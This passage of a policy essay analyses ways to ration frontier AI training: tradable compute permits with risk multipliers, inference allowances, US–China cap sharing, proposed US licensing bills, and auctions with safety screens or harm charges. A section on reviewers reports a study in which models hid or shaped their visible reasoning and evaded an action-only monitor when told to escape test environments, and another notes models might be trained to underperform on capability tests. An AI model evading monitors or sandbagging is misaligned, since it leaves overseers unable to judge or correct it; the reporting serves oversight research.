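Most of the money would go to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend", starting at $45,000 each in 2032, according to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*. These figures are roughly consistent. If all 80 million robots needed a permit at $200,000, the permits would raise $16 trillion, and paying $45,000 to about 270 million adults would cost $12 trillion. But they depend on the economy growing by around 85% a year. Astral Codex Ten instead has the dividend rising from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

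Plan A also sets a ceiling on how capable AI models may be, so a company with permits could not train whatever it liked. The two countries raise the ceiling together, then hold it for some years from the mid-2030s, when models match the best human experts. The auction would give hardware to the companies that value it most, and the ceiling would limit the harm they could do with it. If the ceiling failed, the auction would not keep dangerous developers out.

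Plan A would also require companies to publish their AI research, which would make finishing first less valuable. This requirement is the plan's main remedy for concentration, since smaller companies could copy the leaders' methods, although they would still have to outbid the leaders for permits.

Another part of the plan could reduce those bids. If the deal collapsed, the United States and China would destroy the data centres companies had built under it, so neither could use them in a renewed race. Suppose hardware brings in a steady income and investors want a return of 10% a year. A 5% yearly chance of losing the hardware would raise the return they need to 15% and cut what they will pay for the hardware and its permit together by a third. The dividend would therefore fall as confidence in the deal weakened.

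### Risk-weighted permits

Christoph's proposal is closer to a training cap as a government might introduce it in the next few years. A regulator would decide which training runs were high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability, and cap the total compute for those runs in each period. Developers would buy permits measured in units of compute and could trade them. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the danger of misuse, and set a risk multiplier:

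permits needed = compute × multiplier

Suppose a run needs 1,000 permits before this adjustment, and permits cost $1 million each. The developer would pay $1.5 billion with a multiplier of 1.5 and $0.8 billion with a multiplier of 0.8. It would save money by spending anything less than $0.7 billion on safeguards that lowered its multiplier from 1.5 to 0.8.

The multiplier can also change which developer gets to train. Suppose a careful developer values its run at $1.2 billion and a careless one values a run of the same size at $1.6 billion. The careful developer needs 800 permits and can pay up to $1.5 million for each, while the careless one needs 1,500 and can pay only about $1.07 million for each. The careful developer wins, which is better for society if the careless developer's run would cause at least $0.4 billion more expected harm.

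Accurate multipliers would also stop trades from raising total risk. In the earlier example, one developer's risk was 1 per unit of compute and another's was 5. If their multipliers are also 1 and 5, and the first sells two permits, the second can use them for only 0.4 units of compute. The trade lowers the first developer's risk by 2 and raises the second's by 2, so total risk stays the same.

A fixed number of permits no longer fixes the amount of compute, however:

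total compute = number of permits ÷ average multiplier

If every run earns a multiplier of 0.8, developers can use 25% more compute than the permits nominally allow. Allowing the extra compute would be fine if the runs really had become 20% less risky per unit of compute, because total risk would stay the same. But it would be a mistake if evaluators had become more generous, or if the danger came mostly from the size of the largest runs. A government that wanted to keep total compute constant would have to cut the number of permits by 20%. It could instead grade developers against each other so that the average multiplier stayed at one, but then each developer would gain from a rival's bad grade.

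The reward for safety also depends on the price of permits. At $100,000 per permit, moving from 1.5 to 0.8 saves only $70 million. If the regulator issues too many permits, as the EU did at first with carbon, the move saves almost nothing. A reserve price would keep some of the incentive.

Evaluators would have to set the multiplier before the model existed, based on the developer's security, plans and earlier models. If they could raise it during training, a developer whose own tests found a serious problem might lose $0.7 billion by reporting it. The regulator could discourage developers from hiding such problems by charging much more for concealment than for disclosure, but it would need a good chance of detecting concealment.

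Christoph compares the multipliers to rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. He acknowledges that those rules have trouble with measurement, gaming and enforcement, but argues that imperfect pricing still works better than no pricing. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because before the 2008 financial crisis banks held large amounts of mortgage securities that the rules treated as safe, and many of those securities lost most of their value. His argument is reasonable for ordinary risks, but a multiplier lets a developer pay to take a risk that no government should accept, so governments would need to prohibit some runs.

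He relies on random audits and escalating penalties for enforcement. Revenue from the permit auctions would pay for auditors, evaluation facilities and safety research in countries that lack them. Countries could also agree to accept each other's audits, which would save developers from repeating the same tests.

Developers would need chips as well as permits. Auctionomics, auction designer Paul Milgrom's firm, is working with the trading company OneChronos on a market for computing time. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) explains that one bidder may insist on uninterrupted time, while another may accept breaks if someone else urgently needs the data centre. In today's markets, startups can end up renting compute that doesn't suit their storage or network needs, or lose it to a higher bidder, according to Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building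 The First GPU Auction Market*. The new market would sell the use of chips without limiting training, but similar package bids could let a developer buy permits and computing time together, so that it never paid for one without getting the other.

### Free allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi would cap only inference, to save energy and help small companies compete. They leave training out because they think a general cap on AI development would be unrealistic and would damage research. Inference can take as much computing in a year as a frontier training run. They estimate that OpenAI handles about 2.5 billion requests a day at roughly 8 × 10^14 FLOP each, or more than 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year.

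Companies that use more than a set amount of compute would receive free allowances of electricity each year. The allocation formula, which they take from existing carbon markets, is

A = O × B × C

where A is the company's allowance, O the amount of computing it does, B a benchmark for electricity per unit of computing, and C an adjustment factor. C is normally one. A regulator could lower it for a company that ran on fossil fuels, broke the rules or abused a monopoly.

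Suppose two companies each do 100 units of computing, the benchmark is 0.9 and C is one. Each receives 90 allowances. The first company uses 0.8 units of electricity per unit of computing, so it needs 80 allowances and can sell 10. The second uses 1.2 units, so it needs 120 allowances and is 30 short. It must buy allowances, install better chips or do less computing. Companies can save unused allowances for later years, and they pay heavy penalties if they exceed their limit.

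Bornstein and Bedi prove that their system reduces computing, using a model in which a company's errors fall as it does more computing, x. The company chooses x to maximise

−x^(−k) − ax

where k describes how quickly errors fall and a is the cost of a unit of computing. The best choice is (k ÷ a)^(1 ÷ (k + 1)). If a right to do one unit of computing sells for b, each unit costs a + b, and the best choice falls to (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1)). With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, the company cuts its computing from 10 units to about 7.

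The proof treats the company's allowance as fixed, but under the formula the allowance grows with the amount of computing. Suppose the regulator updates O every year. If allowances cost p and the company uses E units of electricity per unit of computing, then with C at one its net bill is about

p × O × (E − B)

A company more efficient than the benchmark has a negative bill, so it earns more by computing more. If the industry tripled its computing while the benchmark fell by 30%, the number of allowances would more than double. The system would reward efficient hardware without reliably limiting total use. To get a firm cap, the regulator would have to fix the total number of allowances first and use the formula only to divide them.

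The formula also rewards a kind of efficiency that doesn't serve some of the paper's aims. A company that learned to answer the same questions with half the computing would report a lower O and later receive fewer allowances. Measuring output in answers or tokens would avoid this, though companies could then pad their answers.

A small company would gain only a little, because its surplus is proportional to its size. A startup with 1% of a large rival's computing and the same efficiency would have 1% as many allowances to sell. The government would receive nothing except penalties. The proposal was never meant to make training safer and would not do so, but it shows how easily a formula for free allocation can undo a cap.

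### Problems with compute as the unit

A fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow models that would have needed 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP at the start. To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, and companies that had bought long-lasting permits would want compensation.

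Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, warns that agreements to limit compute would be much less effective if small clusters could train dangerous models. Plan A might bring that about sooner by making companies publish their methods, which would help hidden projects as well as legal ones. A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that there have been few sudden leaps in design that work with far less compute than frontier models use.

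Steady improvement in algorithms could also be enough. If China or the United States hid 1.5% of the chips, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the hidden chips could do within four years what all the chips could do at the start. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, which is harder than matching the old frontier. Any such estimate depends heavily on how quickly algorithms improve. Astral Codex Ten accepts that the deal could not last forever and argues that the two countries should use the time to make AI safe within a decade or two.

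Developers could also split their runs. If only runs above 10^26 FLOP needed permits, a developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP could train four smaller models and combine them, or stop below the threshold and resume later under a new name. Christoph lists this among the proposal's unsolved problems. A regulator could add up the compute that went into a model and its predecessors, but it would then have to decide when a heavily modified model counted as new.

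Removing the threshold would close this gap but also cover many companies that don't train dangerous models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

Compute that developers spend after the initial training run is harder to classify, because a model that serves customers can also produce data for training its successor. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals from Plan A's publisher, AI Futures Project, considers requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. A developer could evade this limit by having a customer generate training data and send it back, so the proposal would also forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers'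 data. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check compliance.

A limit set as a percentage of each company's compute needs no auction, because no developer's percentage depends on what another does. But it preserves developers' relative positions. If the five leading developers each used 5% of their compute for this research, their shares of the total research compute would be the same as under free allocation by past use. The total would also grow with every new data centre.

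The same document suggests alternative limits. One would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. A regulator could also set a maximum score on capability tests, though developers might train their models to do badly on them. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research records. Its preferred system would have independent assessors directly estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe and keep it below a limit, such as 1% per month. Of these measures, this is the closest to what the public cares about, but also the easiest for a company to dispute or a hostile government to abuse.

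### Dividing a cap among countries

A cap in one country gives developers a reason to train in another. Bornstein and Bedi call this "AI leakage" and propose free allowances to prevent it. The AI Futures Project argues for starting with a cap in the United States alone. It estimates that American developers are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. On that estimate, acting alone could give the United States about a year before China caught up. A longer slowdown would need an agreement between countries on how to divide the cap.

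In carbon markets, a generous share of permits mainly gives a country money. A share of the world's compute could also bring military power, so governments would be much less willing to trade it. Suppose the United States and China divide their combined AI chips and robots so that the United States has 75% of the chips and 10% of the robots. These percentages are invented, but the United States does lead in AI compute and China in making robots.

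| Rule for dividing the caps | American share of chips | American share of robots |
|---|---|---|
| Existing stock | 75% | 10% |
| Population | 20% | 20% |
| Equal halves | 50% | 50% |

The United States would want to divide chips in proportion to existing stock and split robots equally, while China would want to divide chips by population and robots by existing stock. If officials announced early that shares would depend on existing stock, both countries would build as fast as they could before the count, like the scallop boats that rushed to qualify for quota.

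The initial division would also last, because the ratio between the two caps never changes if both grow fourfold each year. Letting the rates differ would be worse for the side that fell behind. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 150% a year and the other by 100%, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, finds a similar gap in how the countries would settle later disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company discovers how to make models that keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban the method, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critique argues that an agreement between rivals should provide a procedure for such cases, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes, especially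 when either side could respond to a failed negotiation by destroying the other's data centres. It adds that probably no procedure could satisfy both countries, because two votes can deadlock and neither country would want a third to decide.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author argued that open research, combined with each side's power to destroy the other's data centres, would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle disputes case by case. The critic answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing, because they would be accepting a definite danger to their economies in exchange for protection from an uncertain one.

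The reply is a fair defence of open research, which helps even without agreed rules for every dispute. It is less convincing for tradable permits. Companies would bid less for permits if two governments could change their number and permitted uses at short notice. A treaty could at least fix each country's cap for several years and set rules for changing it if inspectors find hidden chips.

Each government would also have to carry out the agreement at home. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that private companies own American laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts protect property, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. The sulphur dioxide market lost most of its value after a court found that a new trading rule conflicted with an older law, and that dispute involved only one country.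 Plan A gives a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt it or something like it.

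## Proposals to license frontier AI after a safety review

By December 2026, members of the American Congress had written three serious bills on frontier AI. Under these bills, evaluators would examine models for danger, and the government could block any it considered too dangerous. Any number of developers could pass, and permission to train would not be sold or traded. One of the bills would also let a regulator limit how fast developers advance, and the regulator might then have to choose between them.

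### What developers already have to do

Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models before release. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained that the administration was applying its oversight unpredictably and using opaque standards to judge national security risk (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. If this description is right, developers cannot easily refuse the review, even though it is formally voluntary.

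The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, under voluntary commitments. Most of the binding American rules come from states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that developers should write, follow and publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will identify and control serious risks. A developer can comply with all of these rules regardless of how many others are training models.

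### The three bills

Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and leave stronger state laws in force. The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and at what stage the government can intervene.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It comes closest to a conventional licence because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models.

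A licence required only for release would not prevent harm that occurs before customers use a model. Thieves could copy it, or its developer could use it to build a more dangerous successor. The timing of the review also affects how hard a developer will fight a refusal. If a developer spends $3 billion training a model that will earn $10 billion, a refusal before training costs it $7 billion in lost profit, while a refusal at release costs it the whole $10 billion because the $3 billion is already spent. Officials would therefore face more pressure to approve a finished model, but they would also know more about it because they could test it.

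The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would intervene earlier. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs also promises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model.

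The emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, it would rise about 11-fold in that time.

The third bill, the FRONTIER Act, began as a bipartisan proposal in July 2026. That version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Large developers would have had to register, publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo an independent audit every year (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The government could have issued emergency orders, which developers could have challenged at a hearing and in court.

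The July bill also covered more than the release of models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk, including from developing or storing a model, of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards, though the government could still block dangerous models.

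Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that they could pass a bill but might meet resistance from the White House.

### Proposals to slow development

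Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants legislation to cover the speed of development as well as the safety of each model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

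If a developer finished a frontier model every four months and used each one to build the next, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about seven months. The developer would then complete fewer than two generations a year instead of three. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals come in stages, beginning with a pause in which companies would stop improving their models. They might, for example, have to spend all their compute on serving customers. The group believes the American government could order this pause with little preparation. Training would then resume under other limits, first on compute use or on the models used in AI research, and eventually on each company's risk.

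Because companies would have to publish their safety research, auditors would not need to decide which research makes models safer and which makes them more capable. They would only check that companies had published the code and results from the share of compute reserved for safety research. A company would have little reason to spend that share on making its models more capable, because its rivals could read the results. Regulators would measure how quickly models were improving and adjust the required shares.

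| Proposal | Who examines models or companies | What the government could control |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Internal use, release, and growth in capabilities or inputs |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Dangerous models |
| Amodei's principles | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Risky training and the use of new models in AI research |
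| AI Futures Project | Independent auditors and risk assessors | All training during a pause, then compute use, the models used in research, or risk |

None of these proposals starts from a fixed number of developers. Even a complete pause needs no rule for choosing among developers, since it applies to all of them equally.

### How a limit on growth could make licences scarce

The SAFE draft contains the power most likely to force a choice. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models, most obviously compute. Hashim and colleagues believe CAISI could ban fully automated AI research by using this power together with its power to require human oversight.

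The quoted wording applies to each company's own development and may mean that each company would write its own limit for CAISI to approve. It contains no method for dividing a total among companies, but none is needed as long as one company's limit doesn't depend on another's.

Suppose CAISI allows every qualified developer to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year for training. Five developers could use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP between them, and a sixth would raise the total to 3 × 10^27. If the government accepts the increase, the licence is still a qualifying licence. If it keeps the total at 2.5 × 10^27, the sixth developer's compute has to come from the other five, and the licence becomes a share of a training cap.

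CAISI could put off the choice by giving every qualified developer an equal share. But if a competitive training run needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the total allows only eight. If a ninth developer qualified, equal shares would be too small for anyone to train a competitive model. Developers would also have reason to set up affiliates that each claimed a share.

A limit on growth rates would cause problems sooner. If each developer could at most double its training compute each year, a newcomer that had used none would never be allowed any. CAISI would have to give newcomers a starting allowance and decide how many could have one.

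Limits on risk raise the same problem. If five companies each ran the 1% monthly risk that the AI Futures Project gives as an example, independently of each other, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year would be

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

With ten companies it would be 70%. No government would knowingly accept either figure, so the limit would have to be far lower or apply to the industry as a whole. If the limit for the whole industry were a risk of 0.1% a month, five companies sharing it equally would get 0.02% each, and a sixth could enter only if the others became safer or did less.

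A shortage of reviewers can also make licences scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the review requirement in one federal plan would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Suppose CAISI has two teams, a review takes 90 days, and five developers each submit four models a year. The teams can finish eight reviews a year but receive 20 requests. After a year, 12 models are waiting, and a new applicant faces a wait of about 18 months. If the law doesn't set the order of review, CAISI will either take models in order of arrival, which rewards haste, or judge which ones matter most, which amounts to a merit review.

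### What reviewers can find out

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has shown that outsiders can learn a lot when a company gives them access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR used such data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also concluded that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated this acceleration, so a reviewer who relied on that report would have underestimated it too.

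Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Such redactions need not be a serious obstacle in a pass-or-fail review, because a government evaluator could see the evidence even if the public could not. They would matter much more in a contest for a limited number of licences. A losing developer would want to know why its rival had scored higher, and the reason might be in material the rival had withheld to avoid helping competitors. Comparative hearings for radio licences were slow and arbitrary, but the losers could usually see the winner's evidence.

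METR was measuring the speed of progress, which is easier to judge than whether a model will behave well when nobody is checking. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that evaluators are losing one of their best sources of evidence on behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it for signs of deception or other bad intentions. But newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

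The institute also told models to escape from simulated test environments with weak security. Newer models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The models were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that they would try to escape on their own. It does suggest that models can get better at passing a test without becoming safer. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring models' visible reasoning. A regulator would therefore have to keep replacing its tests, which would make results from different years hard to compare.

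Reviewers also need to be independent. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), claims about AI safety still depend entirely on tests by the developers themselves or by assessors they select. An assessor may lose customers if it often fails models. The SAFE draft avoids this by using government staff. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. But the government would have to compete for staff with the companies it inspects, which pay some of the highest salaries in the world.

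These weaknesses matter less when assessors check developers against a pass mark than when they rank them. Suppose assessors can estimate a company's monthly risk of catastrophe with a typical error of half a percentage point. If the pass mark is 1%, a company with a true risk of 5% will almost never pass. But if two companies have true risks of 0.3% and 0.7%, and only one can have a licence, the assessors will pick the safer one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

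Real assessors are probably less accurate than this, and they would struggle to measure their own errors. At a risk of 1% a month, a company would cause a catastrophe about once in eight years, so a clean record over a year or two is weak evidence of safety. Reviewers can more reliably check whether a developer encrypts its models, limits staff access to them and stops work when a test goes badly. But every serious developer might pass such checks, just as every serious applicant for a mobile phone licence could find antenna sites.

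### Whether licensing would protect the leading companies

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article. Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. The suspicion is older than these proposals, since OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models several years earlier, before Washington turned against regulation.

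A licence could protect the leading companies by imposing costs that are harder for smaller developers to bear. If reviews, security and legal work cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 40% of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue, but only 0.05% for one with $40 billion. Leading companies may also be able to shape the standard around what they already do. Anthropic, for example, has begun working with evaluators inside the company, so a law requiring them would raise its costs less than those of a rival that had none.

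If the leading developers privately agreed to delay their next models, competition authorities might well treat the agreement as collusion. A law requiring the delay would make it legal, but could also preserve each company's lead and spare them all some of the cost of racing. Amodei admits a tension in Anthropic's own strategy, because the company has more influence over others' safety practices when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the field.

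Amodei's critics disagree about the direction of the bias. Sacks thinks the plan would give those who benefit from it too much control over regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers would regulate too little. He considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to block than it is now. He sees a danger that a leading company will help write a mild law that prevents a stricter one.

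In September 2026, consumer, civic and AI safety groups wrote to the Senate that the government should set binding safety standards because companies cannot be trusted to set their own. Their letter, ARI (2026), also asks for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further. This proposal addresses the worry about companies writing their own rules better than the worry about cost, because officials could still write a standard so strict that only the largest companies can afford to meet it.

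A measure can benefit Anthropic and still reduce the risk of a catastrophe, just as a fishing quota can enrich boat owners and keep crews out of storms. So the motives of the companies asking for regulation don't settle whether a licence is justified. A better test is whether it costs a newcomer more, relative to its size, than it costs an established developer, and whether the newcomer's model is dangerous enough to justify the extra cost.

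### Small developers and open models

The usual way to protect small developers is to exempt them. A discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act applied only to developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But a new company can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it has sold anything. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, described by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, instead tied coverage to large spending on research and development, which would include such a company. The company would then bear the same burden as Google, which its founders might object to, but it would also be creating a similar danger.

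Fixed penalties can fall harder on smaller companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the earlier draft set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, that would pay for about 15 minutes of its compute and infrastructure. The same fine could take a week's revenue from a company just above the $50 million threshold. A penalty set as a percentage of spending on AI development would treat them more equally.

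NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objected that the draft's audits and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets. A small company may have more to lose from a leak, because a single idea can make up most of its value and a large rival could copy it quickly. The law could reduce this risk by banning government evaluators from working for a competitor for some time after a review.

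Licensing is hardest to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A company that finds a fault in a model on its own servers can withdraw the model or block the users who exploit the fault. It cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards from those copies. Because a regulator could not intervene after release, it would have good reason to set a higher standard for releasing an open-weight model.

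The SAFE draft's liability rule would also burden developers of open models more than developers of closed ones. Someone who modifies a downloaded model could make it act in unintended ways without the developer's knowledge, and courts would have to decide whose model it had become. If developers were liable for every modified version, few would publish their models. Companies that sell access to closed models would then lose some of their cheapest competitors, as critics of licensing predict.

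A regulator could soften this by limiting an open developer's liability to dangers that tests should have revealed before release, including tests in which evaluators try to remove the safeguards. Open models that trail the best closed ones would also be easier to judge, because reviewers would already have seen what closed models of similar ability could do. Neither measure would cover models published abroad, which American users could still download unless the government also restricted foreign models. With that restriction, a licence meant for about five companies would start to affect anyone who runs a model on their own computer.

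## Combining a safety screen with a sale or a draw

Reviewers are better at spotting an unsafe developer than at ranking several acceptable ones. An auction ranks developers by how much they value a training right, but doesn't account for most of the harm they might do to others. A government could therefore screen developers for safety, then hold an auction or lottery among those who pass. It could also combine safety and price in a single score, or have developers compete by spending money on safety.

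### Six applicants for three rights

Suppose a government offers three training rights and six developers each want one. All figures in this invented example are in billions of dollars, and net value is private value minus external harm.

| Applicant | Private value | External harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
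| F | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The best three for society are A, B and D, with a combined net value of 15. If the government knows how much harm each developer would do, five ways of awarding the rights give these results:

| Method | Who trains | Public revenue | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | A, B, C | 15 | 13 |
| Lottery without resale | Any three | 0 | 9.75 on average |
| Lottery with free resale | A, B, C | 0 | 13 |
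| Safety screen, then auction | B, D, E | 0 | 14.5 |
| Auction with a harm charge | A, B, D | 18.5 | 15 |

In the ordinary auction, each winner pays the highest losing bid, which is D's 5. C wins even though it would do five times as much harm as D. The lottery does worse because it sometimes picks F. If lottery winners can resell the rights, A, B and C end up with them anyway, as the phone companies did in the 1980s, and the lottery winners keep the money from the resale.

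The safety screen excludes every developer whose expected harm is above 2. That leaves three developers for three rights, so none of them has to outbid another and the government collects only its reserve price, which is assumed here to be zero.

With a harm charge, the government subtracts its estimate of each developer's harm from that developer's bid, and the developers with the three highest results win. Each winner pays its own estimated harm plus E's result of 3.5, the highest among the losers. A pays 9.5, while B and D pay 4.5 each. Developers have no reason to bid more or less than the right is worth to them, because a winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays.

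The charge also rewards partial improvements. If A could reduce its harm from 6 to 4 by spending 1, it would save 2 on the charge. Under the safety screen, A would still fail, so it would have no reason to spend the money. Because developers pay the charge in advance, they cannot escape it by going bankrupt after a disaster, as they could with liability. A risk multiplier has a similar effect, but its strength depends on the price of permits.

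### When the estimates are wrong

The government will sometimes misjudge a developer. The next table gives the net value of each method in three cases where the government awards the rights using the original figures, but the facts differ from them. In the first, A's harm is really 12. In the second, D's harm is really 9. In the third, 4 of C's value is foreclosure value, the profit from keeping D out of the market.

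| Method | Original figures correct | A's harm is 12 | D's harm is 9 | 4 of C's value comes from excluding D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 13 | 7 | 13 | 9 |
| Lottery without resale | 9.75 | 6.75 | 5.75 | 7.75 |
| Lottery with free resale | 13 | 7 | 13 | 9 |
| Safety screen, then auction | 14.5 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 14.5 |
| Auction with a harm charge | 15 | 9 | 7 | 15 |

The harm charge admits A because A's value seems to outweigh its harm. If the harm is really 12, twice the estimate, choosing A instead of E leaves society 5.5 worse off. The screen excludes A either way. When the estimates are right, the harm charge beats the screen by only 0.5, so the screen does better on average if the chance of the higher harm exceeds one in twelve. The government could correct for this by charging A for its average harm across both possibilities, but it would need a good idea of how likely the higher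 harm was.

Neither method helps if a dangerous developer looks safe. If D looks safe but its true harm is 9, both methods admit it and do much worse than the ordinary auction, which avoids D only because other developers outbid it.

In the third case, only 3 of C's bid of 7 reflects useful value, so giving it a right makes society worse off by 2. The screen and the harm charge exclude C because it is unsafe. They would not exclude a safe developer that, like C, was bidding to shut out a rival, so they cannot replace competition rules.

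### Passing a test before bidding

A prequalification test decides who may bid or enter a draw. The FCC checked bidders' ownership and took deposits before its spectrum auctions, and Sweden's regulator rejected half the applicants for 3G licences before scoring the rest. A test for training rights could check how well a developer protects its models from theft, how it has behaved in the past and whether it can pay.

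Officials should finish testing before they see any bids. If they know that a developer has offered $10 billion, they also know how much revenue they would lose by failing it.

They may still be tempted to set a low standard, because a tough one can leave too few bidders. In the example, raising the permitted harm from 2 to 3 lets F in. B, D and E still win, but they now have to outbid F, so each pays 2 and the government collects 6. If E then drops out, however, F takes the third right and net value falls from 14.5 to 10. The agency that sets the standard should therefore not depend on the revenue.

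A reserve price is a safer way to raise money. At 3 per right, B, D and E would all still buy, and the government would receive 9. At 4.5, E would drop out, and the government would still receive 9, but net value would fall to 11. If the government offered only two rights, B and D would have to outbid E and would pay 4 each, but net value would also fall to 11.

Denmark kept the number of bidders secret in its 3G auction, so companies could not tell whether they faced any competition. Keeping that secret would be harder with frontier AI, where everyone knows who the leading developers are and could probably guess which had passed the safety screen.

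### One score for safety and price

In a scoring auction, the seller publishes a formula that combines price and quality, and the applicant with the highest score wins. The economist Yeon-KooChe analysed such auctions in 1993 for a buyer, such as a defence ministry, that cares about both price and quality. In his model, suppliers offer the right amount of quality when the formula values it at its true worth. A buyer that wants to keep more of the gains for itself should reward quality somewhat less, to put more pressure on the strongest suppliers' prices. By the same logic, a treasury that wanted more revenue from training rights would give safety too little weight.

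The harm charge is a scoring auction in which a billion dollars of harm cancels a billion dollars of bid. Real scoring auctions usually award points, which makes this exchange rate easy to get wrong. Suppose safety points fall evenly from the maximum at zero harm to none at a harm of 6, price points rise evenly to the maximum at a bid of 10, and developers bid their full value. With 85 points for safety and 15 for price, B, D and E win. With the weights reversed, A, B and C win. To count a dollar of harm the same as a dollar of value, and so select A, B and D, the government would have to give safety 37.5 points and price 62.5. Those weights are hard to guess, and they would change if the range of bids did.

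Che's model also assumes that winners deliver what they promise. Offshore wind shows what can happen when they don't.

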